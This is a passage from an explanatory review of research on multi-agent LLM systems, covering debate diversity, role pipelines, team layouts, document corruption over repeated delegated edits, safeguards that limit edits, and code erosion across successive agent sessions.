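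Agents that are all right also agree, so low variety is not always a bad sign. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) measured the problem more directly by checking whether agents were right and wrong on the same questions. After twelve rounds of debate, three agents were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when each reflected alone. The most consistent effect of debate was that more agents agreed on the same wrong answers.

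### Two different agents against sixteen identical ones

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, tested whether using different kinds of agents helps more than adding more agents. They used Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on seven sets of questions. Some teams had identical agents, while others mixed models, personas (instructions to act as a particular kind of expert), or both.

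Sixteen identical agents averaged 65.3 per cent when they voted and 65.5 per cent when they debated. Two agents from teams that mixed both models and personas averaged 67.7 and 67.9 per cent. Larger mixed teams reached about 77 per cent.

The comparison favors the mixed teams because the figure for identical agents averages all three models, including the weakest. Yang and colleagues also compared mixed teams with the best single-model team on formal logic, giving the agents on both sides different personas. In debates, the mixed team was slightly behind with two agents but led by 5 to 14 points with four or more. In votes, it ranged from 1.6 points behind to 4 points ahead. On this test, mixing models helped mainly when the agents read one another's answers.

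Yang and colleagues also introduced a measure of variety that does not require knowing the right answers. They turn each agent's output into an embedding, build a table of the similarities between every pair, and scale it so that its eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ, add up to 1. The effective number of channels is then:

K* = 2^H, where H = −Σ λ_j log₂ λ_j

K* is 1 when all the outputs point in the same direction and n when they are completely unrelated. On ARC, a set of science questions, K* rose from 1.20 for identical voting agents to 1.52 for fully mixed ones, and accuracy rose from 81.3 to 87.5 per cent. But variety does not improve accuracy by itself. Different personas alone raised K* to 1.35 and accuracy by only 0.2 points, while different models alone raised accuracy by 2.5 points and barely changed K*.

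Adding agents could still lower accuracy when the agents had different personas. In formal logic debates on GPT-4.1-mini, accuracy fell from 50.8 per cent with two agents to 42.9 per cent with sixteen.

Using several models does not make their mistakes independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer or are more accurate, so mixing models may help less as they improve. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5. At least one of the 15 answered 98.4 per cent of the questions correctly, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time.

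## Planner, executor and critic against a single agent

The agents in SIMAS had different personalities but the same job. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) tested a pipeline in which each agent had a different role, and recorded whether the answer was right after every stage.

The pipeline answers multiple-choice questions. A planner proposes an answer, an executor reads the question and the planner's answer and gives its own, and a critic reads both answers and makes the final choice. Barrak tested it on 263 exam questions (AGIEval), 283 logic questions (LogiQA) and 127 programming questions (PythonIO). GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro filled the three roles in eight combinations.

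### Repair and harm

A stage repairs an answer when it replaces a wrong one with a right one, and harms it when it does the reverse. Barrak's repair and harm rates have a different denominator from the fix and break rates used for self-revision. The published percentages match shares of all the AGIEval questions that a model handled in a role, not shares of the wrong or right answers it received. The counts in this table were calculated from these percentages.

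| Role | Model | Questions | Repaired | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor | Claude Sonnet 4 | 789 | 79 (10.01%) | 2 (0.25%) |
| Executor | GPT-4o | 526 | 12 (2.28%) | 7 (1.33%) |
| Executor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 789 | 10 (1.27%) | 2 (0.25%) |
| Critic | GPT-4o | 789 | 41 (5.20%) | 7 (0.89%) |
| Critic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 526 | 16 (3.04%) | 10 (1.90%) |
| Critic | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 789 | 21 (2.66%) | 2 (0.25%) |

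Combined with the planners' error counts, these figures give an average accuracy on AGIEval of 82.1 per cent after the planner, 86.4 after the executor and 89.2 after the critic. The last figure matches the average final score that Barrak reports for the eight pipelines. The executors fixed 27 per cent of the wrong answers they received and broke 0.6 per cent of the right ones. The critics also fixed 27 per cent and broke 1.0 per cent. At those rates, the break-even accuracy, above which a stage would break more answers than it fixed, is 96 to 98 per cent. Both stages received answers less accurate than that, so both could improve them.

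Barrak concludes that Claude is an excellent executor and Gemini a weak corrector. The repair rates alone are not enough to support this, because the models received different numbers of wrong answers. If each planner made about the same number of mistakes in every pipeline, Claude received roughly 161 wrong answers as executor and fixed about half. Gemini received about 74 and fixed one in seven, but in two of its three pipelines it was reading its own answers, and the ones it got wrong were probably the hardest for it.

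Claude was better at fixing wrong answers than GPT-4o, which received about 142 as executor and fixed only one in 12. But Claude may have solved the questions afresh instead of finding GPT-4o's mistakes. As planner, with no earlier answer to read, Claude got 86.6 per cent of the AGIEval questions right, while GPT-4o got 59.5 per cent.

### The best combination

The pipelines in this table list their models in the order planner, executor, critic.

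| System | AGIEval | PythonIO | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone | 92.4% | 99.2% | 84.5% |
| Gemini, Gemini, Gemini | 93.5% | 99.2% | 85.2% |
| Gemini, Claude, GPT-4o | 92.4% | 99.2% | 83.8% |
| GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini | 90.9% | 99.2% | 80.6% |
| Claude alone | 58.2% | 53.5% | 79.5% |
| Claude, Claude, Claude | 89.7% | 97.6% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4o alone | 43.7% | 69.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o, GPT-4o | 77.2% | 89.0% | 71.4% |

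Barrak recommends Gemini as planner, Claude as executor and GPT-4o as critic. That pipeline tied with Gemini alone on two of the tests and got two fewer questions right on LogiQA. Reversing the order lowered the score by four questions on AGIEval and nine on LogiQA, so starting with the strongest model worked better than finishing with it. Three Gemini stages beat one by three questions on AGIEval and two on LogiQA, but these gains could easily be due to chance.

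Barrak estimates that the pipelines cost two to three times as much as single models, and the slower ones typically took 20 to 25 seconds per question. Gemini alone took 11 to 15 seconds and cost about a cent. The study has no equal-budget baseline, such as a vote over three independent answers from Gemini.

The weaker models seem to have gained far more, but much of their gain appeared before the planner passed its work to another agent. Claude scored 53.5 per cent on PythonIO when working alone and 96.1 per cent as planner, although it saw only the question in both cases. A better prompt or a more reliable way of extracting the model's answer could explain the difference. With GPT-4o in all three roles, the final scores on PythonIO and LogiQA were the same as GPT-4o's average scores as planner. The later stages raised accuracy only on AGIEval, from 59.5 to 77.2 per cent.

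A second set of pipelines passed answers on without the standard format and checks that Barrak calls an accountable handover. On PythonIO, the result then depended almost entirely on which model came last. Two Gemini stages followed by GPT-4o scored 71.7 per cent, close to GPT-4o's score alone, although Gemini alone scored 99.2 per cent. With the accountable handover, the same three models scored 98.4 per cent. The improvement must have come from the prompts, the format or the checks. Recording which agent made each mistake cannot have caused it, because that required the answer key, which the agents never saw.

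Barrak also traces most failures to the planner, and the AGIEval counts support this, since at least 198 of the 228 wrong final answers started there. But the scoring rule attributes a failure to the planner whenever all three stages get a question wrong, even when the question is too hard for any of them. The planner's "plan" is also a complete answer, so the pipeline is more like three rounds of revision than a team that divides up its work.

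### Teams and a single agent under the same conditions

In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a framework called BenchAgent to compare whole systems more fairly. Every system used GPT-4.1 and had the same questions, available tools and scoring. The single agent could use tools and call on a search helper. Five of the six teams had fixed roles or rules for discussion, while the sixth, EvoAgent, searched for better agent prompts as it worked.

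Fu and colleagues ran each system three times on 3,302 tasks from ten benchmarks covering maths, code, reading, reasoning and following instructions. These are the totals from their published counts:

| System | Correct | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| EvoAgent | 79.7% | 30,000 |
| Single agent | 76.7% | 23,700 |
| ChatEval | 74.9% | 103,000 |
| LLM-Debate | 74.7% | 33,000 |
| Jarvis | 69.3% | 8,700 |
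| CAMEL | 68.6% | 7,700 |
| AutoGen | 67.9% | 11,600 |

All five fixed teams did worse than the single agent. The three lowest-scoring teams used at most half as many tokens as the single agent, so they may have done worse partly because they did less work. Doing less work can't explain ChatEval's lower score, because it used more than four times as many tokens as the single agent.

EvoAgent's lead of 3 points came mostly from one benchmark, a collection of reasoning puzzles called BBH, where it scored 94.6 per cent against the single agent's 78.3. Across the other nine benchmarks, it led by 1.2 points. Overall, it used about a quarter more tokens than the single agent.

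The averages also hide some large differences between tasks. ChatEval met all the requirements of 85.3 per cent of prompts on an instruction-following test, compared with 63.1 per cent for the single agent. On the AIME maths problems, however, it got 4 of 90 answers right, while the single agent got 44. A developer interested in one kind of task would learn more from that task's result than from the overall ranking.

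Fu and colleagues also compared the first agent's answers with the final ones for 371 school maths problems in one ChatEval run. The discussion changed 36 answers from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right, lowering accuracy by 8 percentage points. They do not generalise from this result because it covers one system and one benchmark.

### A workflow that creates its own agents

A fixed team uses the same roles for every task, even when a task doesn't need them all. Fu and colleagues also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which can create agents and assign them work during a task. They connected it to GPT-4.1 and ran it on GAIA, a set of 165 assistant tasks that involve finding information, reading files and combining the results.

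Claude Code completed 110 tasks, Jarvis, the best BenchAgent team, completed 77, and the single agent completed 62. Claude Code used about 53,000 tokens per task, compared with 332,000 for Jarvis and 460,000 for the single agent. Claude Code's advantage in completed tasks came from the harder ones. It completed 18 of the 26 tasks in the hardest group, where no other system completed more than seven. On the 53 easiest tasks, Jarvis completed 35 and Claude Code 32.

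This is the best result for any team in the study, but it does not show that creating agents caused the improvement. Claude Code used its own software and built-in tools, worked through tasks in batches and had different limits on how long it could run, so Fu and colleagues treat it as a separate case study. They did not run Claude Code with a single agent, which is the comparison needed to separate the effect of the team from that of the software. The surviving logs contain only three web searches, so they give an incomplete picture of how it found its answers.

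The GAIA results for the other teams may not carry over to another model either. When Fu and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with Qwen3-32B, Jarvis fell behind the single agent, scoring 26.1 per cent against 30.9 per cent. Each GAIA figure comes from a single run.

### Tasks that divide and tasks that do not

The benchmarks in Kim and colleagues' comparison of team layouts help to explain why the same team can do well on one task and badly on another. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in four kinds of team:

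- Independent agents work alone, and another component joins their outputs without comparing them.
- A centralised team has an orchestrator, an agent that assigns the work and checks the results.
- Agents in a decentralised team debate with one another.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets the agents talk to one another.

The largest gains came on questions for financial analysts. A single agent looked up news, then company filings, then further details, and often covered too little. In a centralised team, one agent could read the news while a second read filings and a third looked at the company's operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings.

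The largest losses came on PlanCraft, where the agent makes objects in Minecraft. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the object in three turns. A centralised team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Only the third job was necessary, because looking up a recipe takes one step and every agent can already see the inventory. The team used its tokens on messages about a task too short to divide.

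| Layout | Finance tasks | PlanCraft | Trace-level error factor | Failure rate relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 34.9% | 56.8% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | about 55% | 17.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 60.9% | 33.2% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 60.4% | 34.6% | 5.1 | 1.03 |
| Centralised | 63.1% | 28.2% | 4.4 | 1.01 |

The last column comes from the average success rates over all six benchmarks, while the error factors are Kim and colleagues' own. They derived the factor of 17.2 from the tokens in the agents' records, as an estimate of the extra work caused by coordination failures. It cannot mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often, since the single agent already failed on 53 per cent of tasks. Kim and colleagues put the increase in failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. In their statistical model, the factor derived from the records did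 not significantly predict success once they accounted for other features of the team.

The size of the finance gain is also uncertain. Kim and colleagues report that they matched total reasoning tokens, but the settings they list allow a single agent 10 steps and a centralised team up to 45 (three agents, three steps each, five rounds). Extra steps would be especially useful for research, where an agent can retrieve another document at each step.

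### The 45 per cent threshold

Kim and colleagues suggest that adding agents tends not to help once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 per cent of tasks. The figure comes from a statistical model of the 260 configurations. Two of its terms give the effect of a larger team:

effect of adding agents = 0.040 − 0.236 × P

P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The formula predicts that extra agents improve results when P is below 0.17, a success rate of about 45 per cent, and worsen them when P is above it.

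The break-even accuracy in self-revision gives some reason to expect such a pattern, but the exact figure is uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the threshold could be much higher or lower. The second number was no longer statistically significant once Kim and colleagues allowed for similarity between results on the same benchmark. A different finding, that systems score higher on tasks where a single agent scores higher, held up after that correction.

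Not every benchmark fits the rule. On a set of everyday office tasks, the single agent succeeded 62.9 per cent of the time and the decentralised team 66.4 per cent. On command-line tasks, the single agent succeeded only 34.4 per cent of the time, but the centralised team did worse, at 27.8 per cent.

Tests on three newer models gave mixed support. On web research, Gemini 3.0 Pro rose from 36 per cent as a single agent to 50 per cent with its best team, and Gemini 3.0 Flash rose from 34 to 48. GPT-5.2 rose only 3 points, from 45 per cent. These figures slightly overstate the teams' advantage because they use the best of four layouts. The statistical model predicted that the hybrid layout would be best for all three models, but it was best for none of them.

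### Who should review a design?

The agents in the studies so far mostly worked on questions with a known answer. *LLM Consortium for Software Design Refinement* (Kanamarlapudi and K, 2026) compared 12 ways of producing a software design, which has no single right answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the designs, and three models scored them from 1 to 5.

A single attempt scored 4.51 and cost $0.08. Three rounds of self-revision scored 4.50 and cost $0.33. With a separate reviewer on the same model, the score was 4.49 and the cost was $0.42. Extra stages on the same model raised the cost without improving the score. When a different model, GPT-OSS-120B, reviewed the work, the score rose to 4.61 at a cost of $0.27.

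The highest score, 4.64, came from using a harsh reviewer that could order the designer to rewrite whole sections. The designer's instructions included "Do NOT patch your previous design". Designs made with an earlier version of this reviewer, which only accepted or rejected them, scored 4.43, below the single attempt. These results fit the evidence that starting again can work better than editing a rejected answer, although the harsh reviewer also had up to five rounds.

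Merging three independent designs scored worst, from 3.66 to 4.33. Like Programmer 2 in the navigation app, the merging agent greatly shortened the work it received. It read about 25,000 tokens and wrote around 5,000, so it left out much of what the designs contained.

The differences among the better methods are small, and no person checked the designs or tried to build from them. Kanamarlapudi and K write that all three judges ranked the harsh reviewer first, but their published scores show that only Claude Opus 4.6 did. The other two judges preferred the review by a different model, and one of those judges, GPT-OSS-120B, had written those reviews itself. The safer conclusion is that a second model may add something that another turn from the first does not.

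### The case for separate roles

Separate roles let developers choose a suitable model for each job. The specialist programmer in the navigation app appeared to help, as did the outside reviewer in the design study. But replacing one stage of a strong single-model team with a weaker model can lower performance more than specialisation raises it. Kim and colleagues report that, on web research, centralised teams that mixed models scored on average 12.6 points below teams using only the stronger model. In all three pairs they tested both ways round, the team did better with the stronger model doing the research than directing it, though only by 2 to 5 points.

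Separate contexts may also help. An agent that reads company filings does not need every news page that another agent opened. The finance results are consistent with a benefit from smaller contexts, but they do not separate it from the benefit of additional searches. A critic that never saw the planner's reasoning may be less likely to repeat it, but Barrak's critic saw both earlier answers before giving its own.

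Giving agents different tools could matter more, since tools can bring in new information, but these comparisons barely tested this. In Fu and colleagues' main test, nine of the ten benchmarks offered only a Python interpreter, which left little to divide between roles. Giving every system the same tools is the right way to isolate the effect of how agents are organised, and where one agent can safely use all the tools, there may be no need for a team. But some organisations have reasons to keep tools apart. For example, they may not want an agent that reads unknown web pages to be able to change customer records, which would rule out a single agent with both abilities.

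## A document passed through twenty edits

In most of the studies so far, the agents worked towards an answer that each stage could improve. But office work often starts from a document that is already correct. An agent asked to reorganise, convert or split up that document can do so while damaging parts it wasn't asked to change.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how this damage builds up over many edits. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 types of document, including accounting ledgers, recipes, subtitles, music notation and Python code. After 20 edits, the best of the 19 models they tested had lost about 19 per cent of the content by their measure, and the average loss was 50 per cent.

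### The round trip

To check an edited document, a researcher would normally need a correct version to compare it with. Laban and colleagues avoided this by pairing every edit with its inverse, and each pair is called a round trip. In one round trip, the model splits the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation, into a separate file for each category of expense, then merges the files back into a single ledger in date order. If the model makes no mistakes, the result has the same content as the original.

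Each edit takes place in a fresh session. The model receives the current files and an instruction, but no record of earlier edits and no copy of the original. If one session changes an amount in the ledger, later sessions usually cannot tell what the amount was before.

Some edits would destroy information needed to reverse them, such as the original order of a document's sections. For these edits, the model is instructed to record the order in an extra file.

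The main test chains ten round trips, or 20 edits. It uses real documents of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens and cycles through five to ten pairs of edits for each. The model also receives 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of distractors, which are related files it does not need. They imitate an office where a search turns up more than the job requires.

A model could get a perfect score by returning every file unchanged. Laban and colleagues checked for this by having GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 edits. It classified 93.8 per cent as attempting at least part of the instruction, and 16.7 per cent as attempting only part. Partial edits are easier to reverse, so the published scores may be slightly too high.

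### How a document gets its score

A simple comparison of two texts would penalise harmless changes and could miss serious ones, so Laban and colleagues wrote a parser for each type of document. The parser turns the text into a structured list of its parts. A second program compares this list with the original document's and gives a score between 0 and 1.

For a recipe, the ingredients count for 40 per cent of the score, the steps for 40 per cent and the tips for 20 per cent. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg leaves the score unchanged because the amount is the same, but changing it to 800 g lowers the score considerably, even though only one character is different.

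Laban and colleagues also tested whether GPT 5.4 could do this job by reading both versions and rating how well they matched. When the two versions were similar in length, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the parsers' scores. Some of the disagreement may come from the weights built into the parsers, but the result suggests that a reviewing agent could miss much of the damage even when it can read the original.

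### Results for 19 models

The table shows the average scores of nine of the models, as percentages.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.2 | 74.9 | 66.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
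| Mistral Large 3 | 82.4 | 46.1 | 35.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |
| GPT 5 Nano | 30.3 | 11.4 | 10.0 |

A good score after one round trip (two edits) did not guarantee a good score after ten. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were less than half a point apart after two edits and almost 16 points apart after 20.

Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a type of document if it scores at least 98 per cent after 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level for 11 of the 52 types. Python was the only type for which most models reached it, with 17 of the 19 preserving the code almost perfectly. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (May 2026) reports an average loss of under 1 per cent for Python. Models may do better on Python because developers can train them on code with automatic checks, which are harder to build for most other documents.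 These results are for existing code that should come back unchanged, and code that keeps gaining new features can still become badly structured.

In tests of single round trips with GPT 5.2, documents with a lot of repeated structure lost less than ordinary prose. Edits that split, merged or classified content did slightly worse than edits to individual pieces of text.

Scores have risen quickly. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 14.7 per cent, while GPT 5.4, from March 2026, scored 71.5 per cent. The test includes no models released after spring 2026, so it probably understates what current ones can do.

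### Longer runs and larger documents

Losses slowed as the edits went on. GPT 5.4 kept 94.3 per cent of the content in the first round trip. If it had kept the same share each time, about 56 per cent would have remained after ten round trips, but 71.5 per cent did.

One likely reason is that the edits begin to repeat. In a separate test on 50 documents, GPT 5.4 scored 87.1 per cent after doing and undoing the same edit ten times, but 66.9 per cent after cycling through different edits. Another possible reason is that documents a model handles badly lose much of their content early, and those that stay mostly intact are easier for it.

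Laban and colleagues extended some of the runs to 100 edits. GPT 5.4's score fell from 72.9 per cent after 20 edits to 58.7 after 100, and GPT 4.1's fell from 49.3 to 33.3. These runs reused the same five to ten pairs of edits, so 100 different edits would probably have done more damage.

Longer documents also lost more. The researchers made versions of five documents at six lengths and had GPT 5.4 edit them without distractors. After two edits, the average score was 97.3 per cent for versions of about 1,000 tokens and 90.1 per cent for versions of about 10,000. After 20 edits, the scores were 91.4 and 59.9 per cent. Five documents are too few for precise figures, but the final score fell with every increase in length.

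Distractors, which are unnecessary files, had little effect at first. Removing them raised GPT 5.4's score by 0.4 points after two edits and by 6.3 points after 20. Three other OpenAI models gained 2.8 to 8.4 points by the end. A short test would therefore show almost no harm from distractors.

### Editing with tools

In the main test, the models wrote out the edited files in full. Tools could in principle reduce the damage, because a program can move a ledger entry without retyping it. Laban and colleagues gave four OpenAI models basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code.

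All four models did worse with the tools. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 scored 68.3 per cent with them and 71.5 without, while GPT 4.1 scored 40.4 with them and 49.5 without. The models often used the tools to write out whole files anyway. Only 10 per cent of GPT 4.1's edits relied on running code alone, compared with 45 per cent of GPT 5.4's. The models also read two to five times as many tokens when working with tools.

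The experiment shows that access to tools is not enough, but it provides little evidence about well-designed editing software. Laban and colleagues did not optimise their tools, and they deliberately left out tasks that a short program could complete, such as sorting a spreadsheet.

### A few bad edits cause most of the loss

The average scores fall smoothly, but a single document typically stays almost intact through several round trips and then loses a large amount in one. For example, a merge that leaves out one category file would remove all of that file's transactions from the ledger at once.

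Laban and colleagues define a critical failure as a drop of at least ten points in one round trip. For every model, these failures account for at least 80 per cent of the total loss. GPT 5.4 had at least one in 55 per cent of its runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 38 per cent. Better models had fewer critical failures, and had them later. A user who finds nothing wrong in the first few edits therefore can't assume that the next ones will be safe.

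Documents sometimes recovered a little. GPT 5.4's drops totaled 32.7 points per run on average, but its final loss was 28.5, so about four points came back. A later edit might, for instance, restore a format that the parser had been unable to read. In the two-rate model for self-revision, the fix rate is slightly above zero but far too low to make up for the breaks.

The damage also takes different forms in weak and strong models. Laban and colleagues counted items such as ledger entries to separate missing content from content that was present but wrong. If 90 of a ledger's 100 entries remain after editing and the overall score is 75 per cent, the missing entries account for 10 points of the loss, and the other 15 count as corruption.

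Missing content made up 70 to 73 per cent of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22 to 27 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The true difference may be smaller, because this method counts an entry as corrupted when a model deletes it and invents a replacement. When the researchers labelled individual failures instead, deletion accounted for 28 per cent of failures for Opus 4.6 and 43 per cent for GPT-4o.

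Corruption is harder to notice than deletion because the document stays about the same length. *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (2026) describes similar errors in a working agent that presents flights in tables. In 25 of 943 responses, the agent got an identifier wrong in a table whose rows were otherwise genuine, mostly when the table was large. Counting the rows would not have revealed these errors.

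### Earlier "broken telephone" experiments

Researchers had already studied what happens when models repeatedly process their own text, which resembles the children's game of telephone, where players whisper a message from one to the next. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) used this setup to look for attractors, stable forms that texts drift towards from different starting points.

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate short English texts into another language and back 100 times. One chain, which went through Thai, started with a news story about a lorry driver who paid a fine after his load fell on a car. By the tenth round, the story described a bus receiving the fine. By the hundredth, it described a small car receiving compensation after a collision with a rock and an explosion.

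Texts translated repeatedly through French lost accuracy much more slowly than those translated through Thai. When chains used both languages and two models, the original supported only about 6 per cent of the statements in the text after ten rounds. Stricter instructions reduced the damage, as did making the model's choice of words less random. Repeatedly rephrasing a text in English also distorted it.

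Mohamed and colleagues concluded that some distortion is unavoidable, but they tested only models with seven to nine billion parameters. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) had models pass short briefs, each containing 12 invented facts, through six stages. A strong model preserved at least 97.3 per cent of the facts in every format tested, and all of them when instructed to convey every fact exactly. A model with 1.5 billion parameters preserved 61 to 82 per cent, depending on the format.

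Zeng argues that information collapses only when the model is weak or when each stage has to transform the content. DELEGATE-52 fits this explanation, since its strongest models lose content while reorganising documents. But its documents are many times longer than Zeng's briefs, so length could explain part of the difference.

Accurate copying also preserves mistakes. Zeng replaced a correct name with a wrong one halfway through chains that used the small model. Three stages later, the wrong name was still there in 83 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the format. Nothing else in the brief contradicted the wrong name, so the model had no way to recover the correct one.

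### What DELEGATE-52 leaves out

DELEGATE-52 measures only preservation. The best possible result is the original document, so no stage can improve on it. In real work, a user might accept a small risk of damage to get a useful edit, and the benchmark can't show whether the edit would be worth that risk. It also can't show which half of a round trip caused an error, or whether the first edit was done well.

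Microsoft similarly describes the benchmark in its May 2026 note as a stress test, not a measure of task success or user satisfaction. It puts the loss for strong models at roughly 19 to 34 per cent over 20 edits. Microsoft adds that commercial systems can reduce such losses with verification, human oversight and task-specific software. That is plausible, but the note doesn't measure how much these safeguards help.

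The benchmark may be too lenient in other ways. Real documents are often longer, and users often give unclear instructions and correct them later, whereas every instruction in the test is complete.

### Limiting what a stage may change

Letting an agent change only part of a document could protect the rest, as it might have protected the navigation app's files. *MemMend* (2026) compared local changes with rewriting the whole answer on 886 questions about stored information. Local changes scored an average of only 0.8 points higher out of 100 for matching the wording of the correct answers, and ratings by a model showed no clear difference.

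*PatchWrite* (Yang, 2026) describes a system that limits and checks each change a model makes to a scientific paper written in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Each change may replace one block of up to 40 lines. The system saves the change only if the paper still compiles, every citation has a known source and every reported number appears in the experiment's records. Otherwise, it restores the last version that passed.

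Yang compared two ways of repairing 192 faulty papers and checked whether an unrelated sentence about a model with 12 layers survived. PatchWrite preserved the sentence every time, while rewriting the whole section never preserved it. But scripts made both sets of repairs, and Yang wrote the rewriting script to change 12 to 16. The experiment shows that a paper can compile after an unrelated fact has changed, but it doesn't measure how often a model would make such a change.

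In a test with real models, PatchWrite accepted 75 per cent of the repairs proposed by Qwen3.7-plus. It rejected the rest because they tried to delete a line, which its format does not allow. After Yang told the model to turn such lines into hidden comments instead, the system accepted every repair. The share of accepted repairs that fixed the fault, by Yang's strict test, fell from 94 to 85 per cent, but the share of all 192 faults that the model fixed rose from 70 to 85 per cent because the system accepted more repairs.

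None of the accepted repairs introduced an unknown citation or an unsupported number, but one replaced a fake citation with a real source that belonged to a different claim. Yang did not have the models rewrite whole sections of the same papers, so the benefit of the restriction is unmeasured. In normal use, PatchWrite also rewrites the section when a repair fails its checks, which brings back the original risk.

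Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *REVGUARD*, tested a more flexible restriction. Before any editing starts, a model turns the user's instruction into a contract that lists which files may change, how many lines may change and which text must stay. For a request to change a paper's title, the contract might allow two changed lines in one file and protect the author's name. Ordinary software then enforces the contract, and also blocks an edit from being saved if someone else has changed the document in the meantime.

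Chen and colleagues gave three models 30 LaTeX editing tasks, twice each. The researchers inserted faults during the tasks, such as removing a protected section, to see whether they would reach the saved document. They later added a comparison with Git, a program for tracking and merging file changes.

| Method | Tasks completed | Inserted faults saved |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the whole file | 8 of 179 | 0 |
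| Local changes without a contract | 46 of 180 | 132 |
| Merging changes with Git | 53 of 180 | 123 |
| Contract | 161 of 180 | 0 |
| Contract reviewed by a second model | 151 of 180 | 0 |

Local changes without a contract let through the most faults, so keeping edits small was not enough to make them safe. Git merged the changes without a conflict in 176 cases, but it checks whether two sets of changes conflict, not whether the user wanted them. Having a second model review the contract prevented no further faults, and the models completed ten fewer tasks. In a separate test of 48 runs per method, they completed 46 both with and without the review.

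The contrast probably overstates the everyday benefit of contracts, because the researchers inserted the faults themselves and chose kinds that a contract can detect. They also treat the larger test as formally inconclusive, because their plan required every reviewed contract to be set up successfully and one was not.

Both systems suit small changes in known places. Splitting a ledger by category moves every entry, so a 40-line limit would rule out the edit for any longer ledger. A more suitable safeguard would be a program that checks whether every transaction still appears exactly once, with the same date and amount. The parsers in DELEGATE-52 make this kind of comparison, but the models never received the results while editing.

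## Code that is extended or improved again and again

In DELEGATE-52, the best result was to return a document unchanged. Most programs have to change because their users keep asking for new features, so each agent has to build on the code that earlier agents left.

### Building on earlier code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured how well programs hold up under repeated changes. The benchmark's May 2026 version has 36 programming problems divided into 196 steps, called checkpoints, with three to eight per problem.

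At every checkpoint, a fresh agent session receives a new specification and the previous session's code, but no record of the earlier conversation. The specification describes only the program's external behaviour, so the agent chooses how to organise the code. The agent never sees the tests.

One problem asks for a tool that searches through source code:

1. Search Python files for exact text or for a text pattern.
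2. Search JavaScript and C++ files too.
3. Match code by its structure, using placeholders that can stand for any piece of code.
4. Add more detailed selection rules and automatic fixes.
5. Search Go, Rust and Java files too.

The second and fifth checkpoints will require a lot of rewriting if the first agent scatters Python-specific code throughout the program instead of keeping it in one place, where later agents can add other languages alongside it. But the first agent isn't told that more languages are coming, and preparing for features nobody has requested can make a program needlessly complicated.

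### Measuring erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues measure two kinds of decline. One is structural erosion, in which a program's complexity becomes concentrated in a few complicated functions (named blocks of code that each do a job). This often happens when agents keep adding special cases to an existing function instead of writing a new one.

The measure starts from cyclomatic complexity, or CC, which counts the independent paths through a function. A function with no branches has a complexity of 1, and each "if" or loop typically adds 1. Each function also has a mass that depends on its complexity and length:

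mass = CC × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the total mass that lies in functions with a complexity above 10:

erosion = mass of functions with CC above 10 / mass of all functions

Suppose a small search tool has three functions:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the rules | 3 | 9 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Print a match | 2 | 4 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Find matches | 12 | 36 | 12 × 6 = 72 |

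Only the last function is above the limit, so erosion is 72 / (9 + 4 + 72), or 0.85. If an agent split that function into two with complexities of 6 and 7, erosion would fall to zero, although the program would still have the same decision points. In a small program, the score can therefore change sharply when one function crosses the limit.

Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

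verbosity = lines flagged as wasteful or duplicated / all lines of code

Orlanski and colleagues wrote 137 rules to detect wasteful code, such as a variable that the program uses only once. Verbosity is the share of a program's lines that are wasteful or duplicated, and a line that is both counts once. If a 200-line program has 50 wasteful lines and 40 duplicated lines, and 10 lines are both, its verbosity is (50 + 40 − 10)/200, or 0.40.

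### How the code changed

Erosion rose in 77 per cent of the runs and verbosity in 75.5 per cent. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7. The increase in verbosity came almost entirely from duplicated code, while the density of lines flagged by the rules barely changed.

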